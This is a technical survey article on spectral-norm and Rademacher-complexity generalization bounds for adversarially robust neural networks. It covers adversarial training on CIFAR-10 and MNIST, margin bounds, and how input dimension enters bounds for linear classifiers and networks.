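# Spectral-norm generalization bounds for adversarially robust learning

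## Margin bounds for neural networks and the robust generalization gap (to 2018)

Spectral-norm generalization bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that bound how much worse a neural network can do on new data than on its training data, in terms of the sizes of its weight matrices. The adversarially robust versions apply to networks that must classify an input correctly even after an adversary has changed it slightly. Such networks often fit perturbed training examples almost perfectly but misclassify about half of the perturbed test examples. From 2018 on, theorists tried to explain this failure by adapting two bounds for ordinary networks that first appeared in 2017.

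### Worst-case loss and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers (the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The networks in this literature mostly have the form

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

where $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are the weight matrices, $L$ is the depth and $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. The width $h$ is the largest dimension of any layer, the input included. Training adjusts the matrices to lower a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, a number that is large when the scores favour some class other than the true class $y$.

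An adversary may replace $x$ by any $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$; in the $\ell_2$ norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. The worst-case loss is the largest loss the adversary can cause:

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

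Adversarial training chooses weights that minimize the average of this quantity over the $n$ training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, focused on this min-max problem and gave a training method that much later work follows. The inner maximum has no known closed form for a deep network, so they approximated it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the allowed ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The weight update then uses the perturbed image in place of the original.

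The robust generalization gap is $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$, where $\tilde R(f)$ is the expected worst-case loss on a fresh example and $\tilde R_n(f)$ is the average worst-case loss on the training set. For the 0-1 loss, the gap equals robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy.

### The gap on CIFAR-10, then and now

The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The usual adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet (a network whose blocks add their output to their input) that correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report that the same procedure reaches about 96% robust accuracy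 on the training images and 47% on the test images.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same thing. Their wide ResNet fitted the perturbed training set completely, but its accuracy was about 50 points lower on the perturbed test set. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the drop was specific to the adversarial setting. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust training and test accuracy were close, at around 90%. The robust generalization gap is therefore not large on every data set, and a theory of it has to allow for both outcomes.

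Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it, so every such figure is an upper estimate. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, retests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and reports a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the Mądry network.

The best entry there in April 2026 was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by training on 300 million synthetic images. Much of the rise since 2018 has coincided with the use of more data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compare recent methods, which reach 55–58% without synthetic images, about 64% with one million, 66–68% with 20 million and 71–72% with 50 million, though network type and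 training length also vary between those groups. Small networks trained with little compute remain far lower. A ResNet-18 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reaches 50.45%.

Most of this work gives only test accuracy, so it is harder to say how far the gap itself has closed. According to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the better methods of 2020 and 2021 reached around 80% robust accuracy in training and 60% in testing, a gap of 20 points. The leading model's gap can be at most about 26 points, since training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it is probably much smaller. The models behind Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws were trained on each synthetic image about once, so they had little opportunity to memorize any of them.

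A model can also have a small gap and poor robustness. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), a new training method cut the gap on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, from 14.32 to 2.51 points, but robust test accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 30.98% to 36.20%. A robust accuracy of 100% is not the right target either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score near 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because some perturbed images no longer match their labels. Generalization bounds limit only the gap and do not determine how high training accuracy can go.

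### Margins, complexity, covers and noise

The margin of a classifier at an example is the true class's score minus the best other score,

$$m(f(x),y)=f(x)_y-\max_{j\neq y}f(x)_j .$$

If a picture of a cat gets 3.0 for "cat", 2.2 for "dog" and −1 for "ship", the margin is 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8. A negative margin means the example is misclassified. The robust margin is the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations. If some allowed change to the cat picture brings "cat" down to 2.5 and "dog" up to 2.6, the robust margin is −0.1 or lower, and the example counts as a robust error even though the clean prediction is right.

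Counting errors is awkward for proofs because the count jumps when a score moves by a hair. The ramp loss replaces the jump by a slope. For a chosen margin threshold $\gamma>0$,

$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m\le 0,\\ 1-m/\gamma & 0<m<\gamma,\\ 0 & m\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=1$, the cat picture has a ramp loss of 0.2. The ramp loss lies between the error count and the count of examples with margin at most $\gamma$. Changing the margin by $t$ changes the loss by at most $t/\gamma$, so $1/\gamma$ appears in every bound below.

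Rademacher complexity measures how well a class $\mathcal H$ of functions can fit noise. Draw a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each example $z_i$ in the sample $S$, find the function that agrees best with the signs, and average over the draws:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with a single function has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1. The class with just two members, the constants $+1$ and $-1$, has complexity 0.5 on two examples and about 0.08 on a hundred. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in the class at once:

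$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\ell_{\mathcal F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ and $R_n$ are the expected and the training loss and $\ell_{\mathcal F}$ is the class of losses that the networks produce. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ the last term is about 0.02, so nearly everything depends on the complexity. Yin and colleagues pointed out that the theorem carries over to the adversarial setting at once, since the worst-case loss is also a function with values between 0 and 1. One replaces $\ell$ by $\tilde\ell$ throughout, and the quantity to control becomes the adversarial Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})$.

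One way to control a complexity is to count. The covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\zeta)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in $\mathcal H$ lies within distance $\zeta$ of one of them. Take the lines $g_a(x)=ax$ with slope $a$ between 0 and 1, on inputs between −1 and 1. The five slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the whole class to within 0.1. With $d$ independent slopes the same construction needs $5^d$ members, so the logarithm of the covering number acts as an effective count of free parameters. Dudley's integral turns covering numbers at all scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity. In the form that matters here, with distance measured as the Euclidean length of the vector of differences on the sample, every choice of a smallest scale $\alpha>0$ gives a valid bound:

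$$n\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le 12\int_\alpha^{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\zeta)}\;d\zeta+4\alpha\sqrt n.$$

If $\ln\mathcal N$ is at most $C^2/\zeta^2$, the integral comes to $C$ times a logarithm, and the complexity is of order $C/n$.

PAC-Bayes bounds take a different route and never ask how rich the class is. Fix a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, the prior. Train the network to weights $w$, then add random noise $u$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

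$$\mathbb E_u[L_0(f_{w+u})]\le\mathbb E_u[\hat L_0(f_{w+u})]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\big)}{n-1}}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the error rate on new data, $\hat L_0$ is the error rate on the training set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight, and the prior is centred at zero, the divergence is $|w|^2/2\sigma^2$. With $|w|=10$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.10 for $\sigma=1$ and about 0.90 for $\sigma=0.1$. The bound therefore gives a good guarantee for a network that tolerates large noise in its weights, but almost none if the network needs precise weights.

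### Two bounds for ordinary networks

Both bounds use the spectral norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each also uses a second norm that also depends on the remaining entries. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The (2,1) norm $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $W$, where each row contains the incoming weights of one unit. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3, Frobenius norm about 3.04 and (2,1) norm 3.5.

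Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the following for inputs of Euclidean norm at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every margin $\gamma$ and every choice of weights,

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\,\mathcal R_W}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right),$$

$$\mathcal R_W=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

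Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the average ramp loss on the training set, $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and $\mathcal R_W$ is the spectral complexity. Their full statement uses each layer's distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the identity for a ResNet; the formula above sets these matrices to zero.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a close relative by the other route:

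$$L_0(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\prod_i\|W_i\|^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

where $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$.

The product of spectral norms limits how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input, because ReLU never increases a distance. Five layers of norm 2, for example, can move the scores by at most 32 times the change in the input. Dividing by $\gamma$ compares this sensitivity with the confidence of the predictions. This comparison is essential because multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that a bound with $1/\gamma$ alone would then improve tenfold. In the bounds above, the product also grows tenfold, so the ratio doesn't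 change.

The sums correct for how many directions each layer uses. The ratio $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|^2$ equals 1 for a matrix of rank one and $h$ for an orthogonal $h\times h$ matrix, which stretches all directions equally. The explicit factor $L^2h$ in the second bound comes from the noise. Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in each entry of an $h\times h$ matrix has a spectral norm of roughly $\sigma\sqrt h$, up to a logarithm, and it enters at each of $L$ layers. To keep the scores steady, $\sigma$ has to shrink like $1/(L\sqrt h)$, so the divergence $|w|^2/2\sigma^2$ grows like $L^2h$.

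Up to logarithmic factors, the first bound is never worse than the second, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged. The two agree when the layers have equal norms and all units within a layer have weight vectors of equal length. The second bound's advantage is its much shorter proof.

Neither bound gives a useful number for a realistic network. A network might have five layers of width 500, with each ratio $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|^2$ equal to 10. With 50,000 examples and equally long weight vectors, both bounds come to about 3.5 before constants and logarithms, even under the generous assumption that $B\prod_i\|W_i\|/\gamma=1$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so both bounds are vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with one that counts parameters, and found that theirs can be smaller only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as a few dominant singular values,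 which excludes unstructured random matrices.

Bartlett and colleagues accordingly used their bound for comparisons rather than for its absolute value. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The product of spectral norms tracked the gap between test and training error, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth, and the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. This is evidence that the formula contains relevant quantities, but it does not establish that their sizes are right. They also proved a lower bound showing that, when only the product of spectral norms is constrained, the Rademacher complexity of the class grows at least in proportion to that product. A better proof of the same kind might therefore shrink the correction factor but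 cannot remove the product.

"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" also reports a side experiment related to adversarial examples. Uniform noise of size 0.15 flipped the label of 5.86% of the 100 lowest-margin CIFAR-10 images, against 0.04% for high-margin ones. The paper leaves open whether its bounds could suggest a defence against adversarial examples.

### Why an adversary breaks both proofs

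The proof by Bartlett and colleagues builds a cover one layer at a time. Let $X_{i-1}$ be the matrix of outputs of layer $i-1$ on all training examples. Maurey's sparsification lemma approximates the product $W_iX_{i-1}$ by an average of a few simple matrices. There are few such averages, so they form a small cover for the layer. Induction then combines the layers. Layer $i$ scales the error from earlier layers by at most $\|W_i\|$ and adds its own approximation error. The size of the full cover is the product of the sizes for each layer, and Dudley's integral converts it into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

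Neyshabur and colleagues need just one estimate about networks. If the noise $U_i$ in each layer satisfies $\|U_i\|\le\|W_i\|/L$, then at any fixed input $x$ of norm at most $B$,

$$|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)|_2\le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

They choose the noise so that, with probability at least one half, this change stays below $\gamma/4$. The noisy network then correctly classifies every example that the original classifies with margin above $\gamma$, and the PAC-Bayes inequality gives the generalization bound.

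Both arguments compare two networks at the same input. The worst-case loss does not allow that, because the adversary picks its perturbation after seeing the weights. Write $x^*(f)$ for the worst perturbation of $x$ against $f$. In place of $|f(x)-f'(x)|$ one has to control

$$|f(x^*(f))-f'(x^*(f'))|,$$

in which the weights and the input change together. Xiao and colleagues describe a further difficulty for the layer-by-layer cover. The induction treats the outputs of the first $L-1$ layers as settled before it turns to the last one, but the worst perturbation for the first $L-1$ layers is in general not the worst for the whole network, so each new layer changes the inputs on which the earlier covers rest. On the PAC-Bayes side, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, locate the trouble in the displayed estimate for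 weight noise, which covers a fixed $x$ and says nothing about a pair of different adversarial examples.

The adversarial example can jump even in a model with one weight. Let $f(x)=wx$, let the example be $x=1$ with a label that calls for a positive score, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. The adversary does best to lower the input to 0.9 if $w=0.01$ and to raise it to 1.1 if $w=-0.01$. Changing the weight by 0.02 therefore moves the adversarial example by 0.2, the full width of the allowed interval, and an arbitrarily small change of weight across zero would move it just as far. The two worst-case scores, 0.009 and −0.011, stay close together, but neither proof contains a step that would show this for a deep network.

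## Linear classifiers and the cost of input dimension (2018–2020)

In the one-weight model above, the worst-case score is $wx-0.1|w|$, which does not jump when $w$ crosses zero. A similar formula holds for linear classifiers with any number of inputs, so they avoid the obstacle that stops both proofs for deep networks. In 2018, Yin and colleagues and, independently, Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, used this formula to calculate how much an adversary adds to the Rademacher complexity. Their upper bounds are nearly the same, but Yin and colleagues found that this addition unavoidably grows with the input dimension, while Khim and Loh found that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization.

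### The worst case in closed form

Take two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a classifier that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. The margin is then $y(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the adversary may move each coordinate $x_j$ by up to $\varepsilon$, and the most harmful move lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. Moving one coordinate does not restrict the others, so the reductions add up:

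$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y(w\cdot x')=y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For example, let $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $x=(1,1,1)$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The clean margin is 1.5 and $\|w\|_1=3.5$, so the robust margin is 1.15. The adversary achieves it with the input $(0.9,\,1.1,\,0.9)$.

Khim and Loh gave the penalty for an adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ in any $\ell_s$ norm. It is $\varepsilon\|w\|_{s^*}$, where $\ell_{s^*}$ is the dual norm of $\ell_s$, defined by $1/s+1/s^*=1$. The penalty is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$ for an $\ell_2$ attack, and $\varepsilon$ times the largest absolute value of any weight for an $\ell_1$ attack.

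The ramp loss never increases with the margin, so the worst-case loss is the ramp loss of the worst margin. A standard contraction inequality then bounds the adversarial Rademacher complexity by $1/\gamma$ (the slope of the ramp) times the complexity of $\tilde{\mathcal F}$, the class of worst margins.

### What the adversary adds

Let $\mathcal F$ contain every linear function with $\|w\|_p\le W$, and define $q$ by $1/p+1/q=1$. In this section $p$ refers to the norm that limits the weights, which need not match the norm of the attack. Inserting the formula for the worst margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

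$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big(w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1\big)\Big],\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_ix_i,\quad v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound the two parts separately. The part with $w\cdot u$ gives the clean complexity $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$, because a random sign times a fixed label is still a random sign.

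The other part depends on $v$, the average of the random signs. If $v$ is positive, the best choice is $w=0$ and the term vanishes. If $v$ is negative, the best choice is the weight vector with the largest $\ell_1$ norm in the class. By Hölder's inequality that norm is $Wd^{1/q}$, and a vector with $d$ equal entries reaches it. The average of $|v|$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$, and by symmetry the negative values contribute half of it. Together,

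$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Yin and colleagues state the bound without the factor $\tfrac12$, so in their version the adversary adds at most $\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}/\sqrt n$. They also prove that the extra term is real:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}$$

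for a universal constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Since the maximum of two numbers is at least their average, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives the cleanest proof of the lower bound. Flipping all the random signs does not change the expectation, and neither does replacing $w$ by $-w$ inside the supremum. The complexity therefore also equals the expected supremum of $w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$, and that of $-w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$. Averaging the original expression with $w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$ cancels the penalty, so the complexity is at least $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$. Averaging the two flipped expressions cancels $w\cdot u$, so the complexity is also at least the expected supremum of $\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$. By Khintchine's inequality,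 the average of $|v|$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which gives $c=1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.35$.

Yin and colleagues instead write the supremum as $W\|u-\varepsilon v\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)\|_q$. This expression is too large when $\varepsilon v$ exceeds some $|u_j|$, because the best weight on coordinate $j$ is then zero. The error affects only the constant.

### A shift of every margin

The attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which depends on the weights but not on the image. The extra complexity arises because this amount is not known in advance. A class of constants between $-a$ and 0 would add the same kind of term, at most $a/(2\sqrt n)$. Input dimension matters only because it determines how large the amount can get.

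This makes the lower bound less alarming than it looks. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, argues that the attack only shifts the class of losses, and proposes another complexity measure that doesn't grow under attack for linear models. However, the resulting bound shrinks with the sample size only like $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.996, so the bound is barely better than it would be with one example.

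Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) similarly showed that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues objected that this does not explain the observed difficulty of robust generalization. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own linear theorem unless the shift is large compared with the clean complexity.

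### Why the choice of weight norm matters

If the class limits the Euclidean length of $w$, then $p=q=2$ and the dimension factor is $\sqrt d$. If it limits the $\ell_1$ norm, then $q=\infty$ and the factor is $d^0=1$. The damage an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can do is $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$, so limiting that norm limits the damage directly. A vector of Euclidean length 1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels, but only 1 if it is concentrated on a single pixel.

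An $\ell_1$ constraint removes $d$ from the formula but doesn't necessarily make the bound smaller. A class that includes the evenly spread vector needs $W=28$, which makes the penalty as large as before. The constraint helps if a few pixels are enough for good predictions. The clean complexity of the $\ell_1$ class still depends weakly on dimension. Awasthi and colleagues use a bound on this complexity that is proportional to $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$, which is about 3.8 for MNIST and 4.2 for CIFAR-10.

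This also explains why Khim and Loh reached a milder conclusion from the same calculation. They limited two norms of the weights at once, the Euclidean norm by $M_2$ and the dual norm of the attack by $M_*$, and obtained

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The dimension does not appear explicitly here because $M_*$ can depend on it. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $M_*$ bounds the $\ell_1$ norm and can be as large as $\sqrt d\,M_2$. Whether robust generalization requires many more samples depends on the $\ell_1$ norm of the classifiers that fit the data, which neither theorem determines.

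Khim and Loh also separated the attack's two effects, added complexity and higher training loss. For the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$ at margin $m$, the increase is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_{s^*}$ times the share of training examples whose robust margin is below 1. When every robust margin is above 1, only the added complexity remains.

Awasthi and colleagues worked out the combination of any attack norm $\ell_s$ with any weight norm $\ell_p$. The dimension factor becomes

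$$\max\big(d^{\,1-1/s-1/p},\,1\big),$$

and it appears in both their upper and their lower bound, with constants $\tfrac12$ and $1/(2\sqrt2)$. For CIFAR-10, where $d=3072$, the factor takes these values:

| Attack | Weights limited in $\ell_1$ | Weights limited in $\ell_2$ | Weights limited in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

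The attack adds no dependence on input dimension when $1/s+1/p\ge1$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the weights in a norm between $\ell_1$ and the dual of the attack norm. Ordinary $\ell_2$ regularization qualifies for an $\ell_2$ attack, but only $\ell_1$ regularization qualifies for an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

The columns of the table are easier to compare than the rows, because the same radius allows different perturbations in different norms. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius $\varepsilon$ has Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ when every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$. If the weights are bounded in $\ell_2$ norm, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ increases the bound exactly as much as an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt d$ therefore converts between two measures of the same perturbation.

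### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ per class. The adversary can lower the lead of the true class $y$ over class $k$ by $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1$, and the robust margin is the smallest lead that remains. Yin and colleagues limit each weight vector by $\|w_k\|_p\le W$ and obtain a margin bound in which the attack contributes

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon WK^{3/2}d^{1/q}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

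On CIFAR-10, with $K=10$, $p=2$ and $W=\gamma$, this comes to 0.49. The two-class bound with the factor $\tfrac12$ gives 0.008 with the other quantities unchanged. Most of the difference comes from $K^{3/2}\approx32$, which appears because the proof treats each class separately and adds up their complexities. Yin and colleagues give no matching lower bound here, so the large factor may be an artifact of the proof.

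### From linear classifiers to networks

The linear result also yields a lower bound for deep networks. Consider all ReLU networks with a single output whose spectral norms satisfy $\prod_i\|W_i\|\le r$, and let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs. Yin and colleagues prove that, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the class of worst margins satisfies

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)$$

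for a universal constant $c>0$.

The proof finds linear functions inside the class, following an idea of Bartlett and colleagues. Any number $t$ equals $\phi(t)-\phi(-t)$, since one of the two terms is always zero. A network can therefore compute $w\cdot x$ exactly:

1. The first matrix has two rows, $w$ and $-w$. After the ReLU, the two units hold $\phi(w\cdot x)$ and $\phi(-w\cdot x)$.
2. Each middle layer is the $2\times2$ identity matrix, which passes both values on unchanged because neither is negative.
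3. The last matrix is the row $(1,-1)$, which subtracts one value from the other and returns $w\cdot x$.

The spectral norms are $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$ for the first matrix, 1 for each middle matrix and $\sqrt2$ for the last, so their product is $2\|w\|_2$. The class therefore contains every linear function with $\|w\|_2\le r/2$. Its Rademacher complexity is at least that of these linear functions, so the linear lower bound with $p=2$ and $W=r/2$ gives the result.

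If every input has Euclidean norm $B$, then $\|X\|_F=B\sqrt n$ and the lower bound becomes $c\,r(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)/\sqrt n$. A perturbed input has norm at most $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the attack has the same effect on the lower bound as inputs with a larger norm would.

Yin and colleagues contrasted the $\sqrt d$ here with the clean bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which depends on dimension only through a logarithm. A tighter limit on the (2,1) norms would not remove the $\sqrt d$, because the networks just constructed already have almost the smallest correction factor possible. Their ratio of (2,1) norm to spectral norm is at most 2 in every layer.

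The lower bound applies to the class of worst margins, but the generalization theorem uses the class of worst-case losses, and the contraction inequality cannot turn a lower bound for the margins into one for the losses. For the ramp loss, a lower bound of this form cannot hold for every $r$, because a loss between 0 and 1 has complexity at most 1, while the displayed expression grows without bound in $r$. Even if the class of losses had large complexity, that would only mean that some network in the class has a large gap, and adversarial training might never choose that network.

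As an intermediate step, Awasthi and colleagues studied a single ReLU unit. Its upper bound has the same dimension term as the linear bound, but the clean part drops positively labeled examples whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary can move such an example to the origin, where the unit outputs zero whatever its weights. Their lower bound for the unit contains the dimension factor only if enough training examples remain clearly on the active side of the unit after the attack. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues gave an upper bound for a surrogate loss, again without an explicit dimension factor if the first layer has a small $\ell_1$ norm.

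### When the dimension term is an extra cost

For weights limited in $\ell_2$, the term to watch is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10 it is $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, and on MNIST, with the usual radius of 0.3, it is $0.3\sqrt{784}=8.4$. Whether these are large depends on the clean part of the bound, in which the Euclidean length of the inputs takes the same place. The length of an image is $\sqrt d$ times the root-mean-square value of its pixels. The factor $\sqrt d$ therefore appears in both parts and cancels from their ratio, leaving $\varepsilon$ divided by the typical pixel value. The figures for both data sets, with pixel values between 0 and 1, are:

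| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension $d$ | 784 | 3,072 |
| Radius $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ | 8.4 | 1.74 |
| Root-mean-square pixel value | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Typical length of an image | 9.4 | 30 |
| $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ relative to that length | 0.90 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR-10 the attack adds at most about 6% to the linear bound, or 3% with the factor $\tfrac12$. On MNIST it adds up to 90%, or 45% with the same factor. However, the measured robust generalization gap is small on MNIST and large on CIFAR-10.

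Photographing the same scene at a higher resolution does not change the ratio, because the typical pixel value stays the same. In this case robust learning does not become harder relative to clean learning, even though the formula contains $\sqrt d$.

The dimension term becomes significant when $d$ grows but the length of the inputs does not. For example, adding a black border to MNIST digits to make the images $56\times56$ leaves their length at 9.4, because black pixels are zero, but doubles $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to 16.8, because the adversary can change the border too. The same happens with sparse data, such as documents represented by counts of a few words from a large vocabulary, if the adversary may change every count. It also happens when inputs are rescaled to length 1 while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

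### Two experiments on dimension

Yin and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST with a ten-class linear classifier. They trained on only 1,000 random images to make the gap visible, used the exact worst-case perturbation, and repeated each setting ten times with a fresh sample. In one experiment, they added an $\ell_1$ penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the training loss, and the gap shrank as the penalty grew. The plots shown at ICML 2019 cover $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 and $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.03, and the axis for the gap runs from 5 to 35 percentage points.

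They found the same for a four-layer network (two convolutional and two fully connected layers) trained by PGD on the full MNIST training set. In this experiment, $\lambda$ went up to 0.008, the radii were 0.05 and 0.2, and the scale for the gap ends at 5 points.

This supports the theory only weakly. An $\ell_1$ penalty also limits the clean complexity, so it might narrow the gap even without an adversary. The plots show only the difference between training and test accuracy, so a falling curve could mean better test accuracy or worse training accuracy.

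Their other experiment varied the dimension, without a penalty and with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.015. They reduced the dimension from $d=784$ to $d=196$ by merging each $2\times2$ patch of pixels, with values $a_1,\dots,a_4$, into one pixel of value $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2+a_4^2}$. They increased it from $d=784$ to $d=3136$ by splitting each pixel of value $a$ into four pixels of value $a/2$. Both steps preserve the Euclidean length of every image. The gap grew with the dimension, on a scale that runs from 10 to 35 points.

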